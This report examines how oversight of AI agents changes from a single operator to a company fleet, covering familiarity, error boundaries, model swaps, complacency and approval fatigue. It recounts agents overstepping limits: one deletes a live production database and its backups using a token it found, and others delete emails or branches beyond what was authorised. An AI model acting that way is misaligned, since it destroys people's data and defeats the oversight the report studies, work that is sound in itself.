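# What is lost in oversight when one person with one AI agent becomes an organization with many

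## One person with one agent, and one organization with many

Oversight of AI agents means supervising AI systems that act on their own, so that someone notices and deals with their failures. A person who runs one agent mostly does this herself from memory and habit, because she knows what she asked for and roughly how the agent tends to go wrong. A company with thousands of agents can't work that way, so it relies on logs, samples, software that reads the agents' records, and staff who never worked with the agent they are checking. The company keeps only some of what the lone user knew, though some of its methods may be better than hers.

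### What an agent does in one run

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and by acting through tools such as files, email or a command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer). Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A mail filter moves every message from a certain address into a certain folder because somebody wrote that rule. If a user tells an agent to sort her inbox and show her what needs an answer today, the agent has to work out its own rule from the goal, the mail and whatever it remembers. Foster gives agents four properties: they persist and build up a history, decide for themselves when to act, have goals, and work in surroundings that nobody fully described in advance. Older programs had some of these properties,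 but the combination in one general-purpose system is new.

Suppose a landscape architect asks her agent to sort her inbox. The agent calls the email tool and gets a list of sixty unread messages. It opens the ones with unclear subject lines, puts client mail at the top, archives the newsletters, drafts two replies and writes her a short summary. A run is one task like this, carried out from start to finish. Its transcript is the full record of the run: the messages, every action, and the model's written reasoning where the software keeps it. The architect is the agent's operator, the person who gives it tasks and works with it directly. A reviewer is someone who checks the work without having assigned it.

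She reads the summary, glances at the archive and sees that the agent has filed the city's planning bulletin with the newsletters. That would look right to anyone else, but she is waiting for a permit decision, which the city publishes in the bulletin, so she moves it back and tells the agent to leave it alone in future.

### The personal assistant

OpenClaw is a program that runs this kind of assistant on a person's own computer and connects it to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In May 2026 its developers wrote in their security guidance that they assume "one trusted operator boundary per gateway (single-user, personal-assistant model)". The gateway is the central program that messages and commands pass through, and the developers assume that everyone who gets past it is equally trusted. All users share one set of permissions, so if several people can message an agent that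 has tools, each of them can direct it to do anything it is permitted to do. By default the agent also runs commands on its host computer without asking for approval, which the developers describe as intentional. That seems reasonable when the person giving the orders also owns the files at risk.

By September 2026, the developers had widened the design to cover "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. Permissions were still shared, and a single operator still got no approval prompts by default.

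The assistant also has a simple, lasting memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent writes plain text files: an optional one for the user's stable preferences, one for long-term facts and decisions, and a set of daily notes. The model remembers only what it has saved to disk. OpenClaw keeps transcripts on disk too, so the architect can open a file and read what her agent has retained about her. What she has learned about the agent, such as that it mistakes official bulletins for newsletters, is only in her head. That works well as long as she is the only one checking.

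OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* adds three records to every session: the creator, who never changes; the owner, who is currently responsible for the work and can hand it to someone else; and the participants, who are the people and other agents that have given it input. A team can use these to see who started a piece of work and who is responsible for it. They don't restrict anyone, since everyone who can operate the agent can still make it do anything it is able to do. The software hides these labels when there is only one owner and nobody else has taken part.

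### The company fleet

A fleet is a large number of agents that one organization runs and whose overseers do not all know every agent. In March 2026, Microsoft had more than 500,000 agents in view across the company, according to its *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. Over the previous 28 days, they had produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees. The most widely used agents handled research, coding, sales intelligence, customer triage and staff questions about HR. These figures are partly advertising, because they come from a product announcement and Microsoft sells Agent 365, the tool that did the counting. They average out to roughly one response per agent every eight days. Presumably a few agents are very busy and a great many run so rarely that people have little chance to get used to them.

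Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), a trade-press report from August, describes how Microsoft keeps track of its agents, which are too numerous to review manually. A central registry lists each agent's owner, the platform it came from, where its maker published it, its intended users and whether it is still in service. Administrators use the registry to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. They use rules, scripts and bulk actions to decide which agents to look at first, based on permissions, connections to other systems and patterns of use. When an agent called Cowork became the company's most widely used within weeks, administrators could analyze session activity and locations for its 58,000 active users in minutes, which they could not have done through personal acquaintance. But the registry has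 no field for how a particular agent tends to go wrong.

In the architect's office, one operator has one agent and has watched its whole history build up. This report calls this a one-to-one deployment, and it requires no search for ownerless agents. In an organization with a fleet of agents, people change jobs, and an agent can lose its owner. Microsoft deletes an individual's agent when that employee leaves. A team's agent falls under a different rule, which depends on people formally confirming that they are accountable for it, so the agent can still exist after everyone who worked with it has left.

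### Four conditions of oversight

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, break effective oversight into four conditions. Knowledge is the overseer's understanding of what the agent can do, how it works and where it fails. Observation is seeing and making sense of the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its final output. Control is the ability to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data or requiring confirmation before certain actions. Intervention is stepping in soon enough to matter, whether to pause the agent, redirect it, undo what it did or shut it down.

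Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. But Passi and Singh find that builders mostly provide intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of an agent's work.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology lab illustrates why the account matters. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab's norm is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true mean, so the numbers fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The team found the problem only when they went back through the steps, and they recognized it because they knew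 the lab's norm. Someone who didn't know the norm might well have passed the work again, even with a complete record.

The architect meets all four conditions for her inbox without thinking about it. In a fleet, they tend to be split among different people. Microsoft is dividing the work among AI administrators, administrators of agent identities, and teams for security, compliance and governance, with separate products to manage identities, protect data and watch for threats while agents run. One group may then be able to cut off an agent's access while another sees its behavior, and the owner who knows what the agent is for may work elsewhere in the company. Garima Tiwari, a product manager on the project, told Redmond Channel Partner that she had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but the hardest part was building a weekly routine in which all these teams look at the same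 picture and act together. Passi and Singh similarly call oversight a problem of communication between people as much as one of control over AI. They want organizations to match their oversight to the scale of deployment, with controls for individual users, review practices and escalation paths for teams, and audits for the whole organization.

### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how people oversee agents at work, while most writing on oversight is about how they should. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers who use coding agents in their jobs, and identifies four kinds of oversight work.

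One form of control is set beforehand, through settings and standing instructions. A developer in the study kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another considered the agent's base instruction file the most important asset in the setup and revised it constantly. Others left everything on the defaults.

The developer and the agent also draft a plan together and cut the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes the few crucial lines of code to show the agent what they want. One participant had learned from experience not to skip this planning, because without it the agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project. Another said it helped to have a sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time. That sense is familiarity, the knowledge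 of a particular agent, its tasks and its setting that comes from working with it over time.

Live monitoring, which is probably what people picture when they hear "oversight", was rare. Most participants never made a point of following the agent's reasoning as it worked. Those who noticed trouble midway relied on crude signs, such as a run taking far too long. Correcting an agent mid-run didn't work well, and one developer had given up trying and instead stopped the agent, rewrote the instructions and started over.

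Participants talked most about later review, and their habits varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Between these extremes, developers nearly always took shortcuts, such as skimming, treating the agent's plan as a faithful description of what it had done, or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". So the person operating an agent may not know enough to oversee it.

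The sample is narrow, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the authors' employer, and most were at well-resourced firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The researchers sought out experienced, heavy users, and these participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why so few watched the agents work. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four kinds partly reflects their questions. The interviews date from July and August 2025, a long time ago in this field. The study is good evidence that these kinds of work exist, but not of how common each one is.

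However, these developers were operators describing agents they had put to work themselves. Operators set limits, plan and watch before a run ends. A reviewer who arrives afterwards has only the transcript and the result, and wasn't there when the operator and agent agreed on the task. One participant was already partly in that position, because another team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model, and the developer just lived with the effects.

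### The hours

Reviewing runs afterward means reading their transcripts. If an operator starts 20 runs a day and spends five minutes on each transcript, the reading takes 100 minutes, which is tedious but possible. At the same pace, an organization with 10,000 runs a day would need about 833 hours of reading, or about 104 people reading for eight hours a day. These numbers support Foster's argument that overseeing agents becomes a matter of allocating attention, whereas overseeing older software was a matter of giving commands.

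Five minutes is also optimistic. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to answer a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If every run took that long, reading 20 would fill a ten-hour day and reading 10,000 would take 5,000 hours.

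So an operator who gets through such a log in five minutes is skipping most of it. She can do that because she knows what she asked for, which steps the agent handles well and where it made mistakes last week. The company can hire its 104 readers, or several times as many, but they won't know what the missing reader knew. None of them is waiting for a permit, so to them the planning bulletin is one more newsletter.

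## What someone who knows an agent actually knows

The architect's advantage over all 104 readers came mostly from familiarity with the agent, and very little of it from knowledge of AI. This familiarity has four parts, and a person can have some of them without the others.

Intent is what the operator meant by the task, including whatever she didn't type. The architect never mentioned the permit.

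Error tendencies are the ways in which this particular agent goes wrong. Hers misfiles official bulletins, which she found out by seeing it happen.

Local norms are what normal work looks like in this setting, such as the fruit-fly lab's rule for averaging.

In a one-to-one deployment, the person who knows the agent also has a stake in its work and the authority to stop it. Stake and authority are a position more than a kind of knowledge, so counting them as familiarity is a slight stretch. The architect suffers if the bulletin goes unread, and she can stop the agent without asking anyone. An analyst who notices a strange run in someone else's department may have nothing to lose and may have to persuade somebody else to pause it.

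People act on this knowledge without noticing that they have it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, points out that the limit a person counts on may be a written rule, a sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer) or just a habit they have seen the agent follow. If an agent has always asked before deleting files, its operator may come to rely on that, even though no setting requires it. When the habit fails, correction often comes after the agent has changed something real.

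Expertise in the subject and general practice with the tool both look a lot like familiarity. A planning lawyer who has never seen the architect's agent would know from expertise that a permit bulletin matters. A friend who has run OpenClaw for a year on his own computer knows from practice how to write standing instructions and stop a run. Either would probably oversee the architect's agent better than a random stranger, but neither knows that the agent misfiles bulletins or that the architect is waiting for one. The distinction matters because the two largest studies of people working with agents measure practice and expertise, and provide little evidence about familiarity.

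### Practice with the tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user by default to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let it run, and they can interrupt it at any point. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

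The favorable reading is that experienced users have learned where their attention is useful, so they no longer approve every harmless file edit but step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic leans toward this reading and sees signs of active monitoring and "more honed instincts". The other reading is that people come to trust the agent whether or not it has earned that trust. People who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Part of the rise in interruptions would therefore happen under either reading, because interrupting is the main way to object once the prompts are gone.

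An experienced user's auto-approval and interruption rates don't show how many of the agent's mistakes she catches. Suppose she auto-approves everything, 10 of her next 100 turns go wrong, and she interrupts nine of the 100. If eight of those interruptions land on bad turns, she has caught 80% of the mistakes. If only two do, because she mostly interrupts when the agent is slow, she has caught 20%, and she has also switched off the prompts that might have stopped the rest. In both cases, the data would show auto-approval and a 9% interruption rate.

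The reasons users interrupt an agent give a little evidence of what an operator knows. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which an operator can do and a stranger often can't. Another 17% came from the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, which a stranger could also notice. In 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

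Among Anthropic's staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Perhaps the models had improved and needed less help. A change in how often people step in is not, by itself, a sign of good oversight.

Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners toward approving everything. Software is also unusually easy to test, it adds, so the pattern may look different in other fields. Anthropic's list could also include selection, since people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay. "Experience" here means sessions with Claude Code in general, possibly across dozens of unrelated projects, so the study mainly measures practice with the tool. Some of that practice must be knowledge of how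 Claude errs, but the data can't separate that knowledge from the rest.

### Expertise in the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent the user. A session counted as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28 to 33% of the time.

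The gap remained when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else. These comparisons reduce the chance that the gap exists only because experts picked easier or more suitable tasks. Among sessions that hit trouble, verified success also rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up without a line of code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, and deep mastery added only a little more.

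The ratings are the weak point because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes smoothly could make its user look more expert. Requiring hard evidence of success helps, but the user's explicit approval can count as evidence, and some people are more likely to say thank you. The researchers checked the ratings against automatic records and a stronger model, but they concede that such classifiers are hard to validate.

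Even if every rating is right, the study measures knowledge of the subject, not of the agent. It rates expertise separately for each task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the month-end case it mishandles, both of which she could do on her first day with the agent. The listed controls don't include how long someone had used Claude Code, and the sample of about 235,000 people averaged fewer than two sessions each, which is too few to show people getting to know an agent.

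Some of what the accountant knows about the end of the month is probably peculiar to her firm, so her example overlaps with knowledge of local norms. Subject knowledge is clearly useful for oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call it a prerequisite for stepping in when automation fails. A company can also hire people who have it, so it is much easier to supply for a fleet of agents than the knowledge that one agent misfiles bulletins.

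### Learning where an AI errs

To measure only what people know about an AI's error tendencies, researchers need a task in which knowledge of the subject is useless. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used such a task in *Beyond Accuracy*. In their online game, paid workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so players could not get better at judging the objects, but they could learn Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on every small circle and nothing else.

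In each round, a player either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer paid 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts breaks even on average, because she gains 3.2 cents a round from right answers and loses 3.2 from wrong ones. A player who knows Marvin's error boundary, meaning exactly when Marvin fails, avoids the losses and earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

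On average, players learned the rule for when Marvin failed. One worker, for example, first noticed that it failed on small red circles. She then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, started overriding it on those, and made a mistake on a red one again. Finally she worked out that color was irrelevant, and from then on she made almost no mistakes. Players did worse when the rule had more alternatives, when the objects had more visible features, or when Marvin's failures were more random. If Marvin usually failed on small circles but never elsewhere, players still improved with time. But if it failed on 85% of small circles and 15% of everything else, the share of players choosing correctly stayed near 50%.

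That last condition is probably the closest to overseeing a modern agent, whose mistakes can turn up almost anywhere. The game was also easier than overseeing a real agent because each round was a single judgment and players learned the result immediately. An operator may not find out about a misfiled email for weeks, if ever.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues. They had people play 150 rounds and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% at round 75. For some players, the new Marvin made no errors that the old one hadn't made, and their scores improved. For others, it was also 85% accurate but failed on some objects it used to get right. Those players did worse than people who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the error boundary again.

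The researchers give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old version's 50 errors are all among younger patients, whose results she checks, so she catches them. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all among elderly patients, whose results she no longer checks, so she misses them.

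Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained simple classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, results improved on every dataset, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. They also found that by adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

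Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On one coding benchmark, each old version had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu tried several ways to predict which answers an update would break, including the model's own confidence, but no method was best in every case. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports similar losses in six model families that judge search results, though minor updates could be more stable.

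Newer tests of whether people learn a model's errors have had mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, gave 20 people written descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses. Afterward, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would fail. But most participants were doctoral students in the field or their friends, they answered the same questions both times, and there was no untaught group for comparison. Some people also applied the lessons too widely, and accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%. Still, written descriptions seem to pass on some knowledge of a model's error tendencies.

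Using an agent may teach people less about it than one would expect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave users the same models with either flattering or modest descriptions. Their opinions after use depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become, not on how well they had done the task. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people chat with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rate traits such as sycophancy. People who could see measurements from inside the model gave more accurate ratings than those who had only the conversation. But the researchers scored the ratings against those same measurements, which explains some of the gain. Ten minutes is also very different from a year with one agent, and nobody seems to have run the year-long experiment.

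### A new model with the old memory

Suppose the architect's provider replaces her agent's model overnight but leaves its memory files unchanged. The agent still has her preferences, its daily notes and the instruction about the planning bulletin. Zhao and Zhao's *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would count it as the same agent, because it defines an agent by its identity, memory and software and treats the model as a replaceable part. They mean that the agent's records and authority continue, and they accept that a different model may differ in competence and style.

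That difference is the problem for oversight. The architect still knows what she wants and what her office's mail normally looks like, and she can still stop the agent. But like the doctor after the update, she no longer knows what errors it tends to make. The new model may handle bulletins perfectly but send replies that she only wanted drafted, an error she has never had a reason to check for.

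Whether she knows about the change matters a great deal. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows 246 people who chose to move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with the old model, they were phrasing requests in nearly fixed ways. They knew they had something new to learn, and with the new model their phrasing became as varied as a beginner's again. People who don't look for a change may carry on as before. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system even when an update made it worse.

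Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this thought experiment in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three open models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They then tested each model in workplace scenarios where someone pushed it to break a rule. Gemma followed the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Swapping Gemma for either of the others changed behavior by more than chance would explain, but swapping GLM for DeepSeek did not. Asking the agent would not have revealed these differences, because every model promised strong compliance in every run.

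The differences are small (3.3 percentage points or less), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The scenarios were also multiple-choice, which may hide differences in how the models approach a task. So the swap doesn't always lose much, but an operator can't tell in advance whether it will.

Some of her knowledge may even survive a change of model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that different language models make very consistent errors on everyday reasoning problems, and that changing a single word could lead them to the same mistake. A general warning about such errors would still apply to the new model, but it is much less detailed than what she knew about her own agent.

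The agent's old memory may not work as well with a new model, either. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models answer questions from each other's notes. Compared with using its own notes, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 points and the other's fell by 13.3. Facts stored in a fixed format carried over almost unchanged. The architect's agent keeps its memory as ordinary text, so a new model might understand less of what the old one wrote about her, including what she intended.

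### The old model with no memory

If the model stays the same but somebody deletes the memory files, the architect still knows what she means by her requests, but the agent no longer does. For months she could ask for "the usual summary" and leave out the details because the agent shared her understanding of what she wanted. After the deletion, she has to spell them out again.

The agent's error tendencies come from the model, so they remain after its memory is wiped. It had stopped filing the planning bulletin with the newsletters only because her correction was in a memory file, and without that file it makes the mistake again. If she knows about the wipe, she can predict this and check the archive, but otherwise she has no reason to resume the checks she probably stopped months ago.

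Kang and colleagues also tested a version of this by removing the description and the memories while keeping the task's own rules. Gemma's compliance fell by 5.8 points, while the change for GLM and DeepSeek was too small to distinguish from chance. The models' memories were three short notes they had written themselves, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of losing months of real history.

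The architect can repair most of the damage from a memory wipe in an afternoon by retyping her preferences. She could also have the agent rebuild its notes from old transcripts, if those are still on disk. Learning a new model's errors takes longer, because she has to wait for them to happen. In a fleet, the memory may be harder to recover than knowledge of the model's errors. If an agent's owner has left the company, its memory may be the only remaining record of what anybody wanted from it, and nobody can retype it after a wipe. But the company may have hundreds of other agents running on the same model, and people who have seen how they fail.

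### What carries over between copies

Two agents that run on the same model share all of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Knowing one agent's mistakes therefore helps you predict the other's, which is much less true of two accountants. Given the same instructions and memory, the two agents should behave much alike. Kang and colleagues checked this by running each of the three models again in a fresh session, with the same description and memories. Compliance changed by 0.2 to 0.8 points, which is within chance. So if one agent in a fleet tends to give in when a manager is in a hurry, a reviewer has good reason to suspect that others on that model do too.

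This gives a fleet an advantage over the architect. A company with a thousand copies may see in a week an error that her one agent would make once in several years, but someone has to notice that the incidents are related.

Copies of an agent can behave differently once they have separate memories and instructions. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Gemma with the notes differed from Gemma without them by 5.8 points, more than Gemma differed from either of the other models when all three had the same notes. For GLM, the notes made almost no difference. How far knowledge of one agent applies to another therefore depends partly on how strongly their model responds to what is in its memory. It also depends on their instructions. When Karny and colleagues sent a model messages that invited flattery, its sycophancy score rose more than twice as much under instructions to be a bold role-player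 as under instructions to be a helpful assistant, though both increases were small.

Knowledge of one agent carries over even less to an agent with different tasks, because an error tendency only shows in work where the error can occur. An agent that books meeting rooms may run on the same model as the architect's agent for years without ever handling an official bulletin it could misfile. An agent that sorts mail at a law firm could easily make the same mistake with court notices. The architect could warn the firm to look for them among the newsletters, but she couldn't tell it which notices its lawyers are waiting for.

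## When knowing an agent well makes oversight worse

The architect also uses what she knows about her agent to decide what she can leave unchecked. She has corrected it about the planning bulletin and watched it sort her mail properly for a few months, so she no longer opens the archive. This saves her time every day, and on almost every day she misses nothing important. But if the agent ever archives something important again, she won't be looking. Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system less than they should because it has worked well so far.

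### Clean runs and less checking

Suppose she reads all of the first 50 runs, half of the next 50 and one in ten after that, as long as she finds nothing wrong. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one run out of ten is almost certain to make one in the first 50, while she is still reading everything. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one run out of 200 has a 61% chance of completing the first 100 runs without one. If its first mistake comes after that, she has only a 10% chance of reading that run. Overall, she has about a 37% chance of catching the more reliable agent's first serious mistake, even if she recognizes every mistake she reads.

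She is still better off with the reliable agent, which makes about five serious mistakes in 1,000 runs while the other makes about 100. Reading less of its work is also sensible if its mistakes are easy to fix. Clean runs are evidence of how rarely an agent fails, but she learns hardly anything from them about how much damage a failure would do.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review the experiments on complacency and find that it sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They connect it to automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid even when it is wrong. People may then miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out (an error of omission), or they may follow its bad advice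 (an error of commission). They report that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that experience makes an operator safe. A year with an agent probably makes her better at recognizing its mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that she checks for them. However, the review is older than today's agents, and people can become complacent about a system they have no personal history with. A fleet reviewer with fifty transcripts to read and a monitor that is usually right is also juggling tasks alongside a mostly reliable machine. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust familiarity, but they don't show that strangers would do better.

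Mitchell and colleagues add a slower problem, which is that operators lose their skill. They apply what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system handles by itself, the less its operator practices and the less prepared she is when it fails. A complacent operator could find the mistake if she read the run, but one who has lost the skill misses it even when she does. They are arguing a position, and much of their evidence comes from older automation and from chatbots, so it is still unclear how fast people who oversee agents lose skill.

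### Approving without reading

An operator can become complacent even when her agent must ask permission before each action, because she can approve a request without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a perfectly attentive person would also accept most of it. Like the interruption rates of experienced users, the figure doesn't show how many of the agent's mistakes people catch. Measuring fatigue would require knowing what share of dangerous proposals people accept, and whether that share rises as they get used to the agent. Anthropic also published the figure while introducing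 a feature that hands most approvals to a model, so the company had some interest in showing that approval prompts achieve little.

However, one of Anthropic's examples makes the fatigue plausible. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A permission prompt for that deletion would look like what the user had just requested. Anthropic calls such behavior overeager and says it is hard to catch because it resembles reasonable problem-solving but goes further than the user authorized. Someone who has watched the agent solve problems sensibly for months would probably click "approve".

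### Understanding less of one's own work

Knowing an agent is also different from knowing what it has made. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. A random half of the students got an agent that edited the code directly and let them accept or reject its changes. The other half got a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on the same model.

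Afterward, each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in each question. Six questions tested whether they remembered the code, and six tested whether they understood what part of it did or what would happen if it were changed. The researchers had not warned them about the questions. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot.

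Students with the agent built the first version faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they had to extend the game, they did slightly better than the chatbot group because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that first version. Beginners with the agent also produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so a manager could not have told from the code who would be able to oversee it.

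The students who let the agent's changes through by typing the next request got about 62% of the questions right, while those who accepted changes file by file got about 78%. These groups had only six and seven people, and the file-by-file reviewers had also known more web programming beforehand, so the reviewing habit may not be the cause. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The students noticed that they understood less but preferred the agent anyway, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

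A single session with students can't show what happens to someone who works with an agent for a year, and Balepur and colleagues didn't test whether a stranger would have understood the same code better. But the operator's advantage over a stranger was supposed to come partly from being present for the work, and these students were present and still didn't know their own code well. The architect can see at a glance where an email went, but a few hundred lines of JavaScript take longer to understand.

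### Two failures with one operator

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. The agent had a routine task to do in a test copy of the system. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

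According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent ran into a login problem, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and went looking for a token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Somebody had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full power to delete live data, and the hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The AI Incident Database records that Railway later helped recover data.

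Nobody could have read that command and reacted within nine seconds, however well they knew the agent. Familiarity might have helped earlier, if someone had already seen the agent search for passwords when it got stuck. But the most dangerous thing in the setup was the token, and someone who had never seen the agent work could have found it from a list of the company's tokens and what each one permits.

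Summer Yue's case is closer to complacency. Yue directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which means that she studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, so she should have been about as good an overseer as a personal assistant could have. In February 2026, she connected her OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but, in the words that TechBriefly (2026) quotes, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. On the real one, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. (The AI Incident Database is more cautious and lists the incident as an attempt to delete emails.)

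Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the inbox was probably too big. When a long session exceeds what the model can read at once, the software compresses the earlier part, a step called context compaction. The compressed version probably left out her instruction to wait. Beforehand, she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, though she thought she might have missed something.

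Yue had expertise, practice with the tool, a stake in the result and weeks of history with this agent. But that history came from an inbox presumably too small to trigger compaction, so she could not have seen this failure in it. If anything, it made the next step look safer than it was. The architect has similar evidence about her agent, which has only sorted about sixty messages at a time.

Both incidents made the news because they went badly. News outlets don't report the cases in which an operator notices something odd and stops her agent in time, so these two incidents can illustrate how familiarity fails but not how often.

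### Auditors and the familiarity threat

Some professions treat closeness as a hazard and have rules about it. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of people outside it, such as investors, and often returns to the same client for many years. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a "familiarity threat", the risk that after a long or close relationship with a client, an accountant will become "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". The code requires accountants to identify this threat, judge how serious it is, and remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level, but it doesn't ban long relationships.

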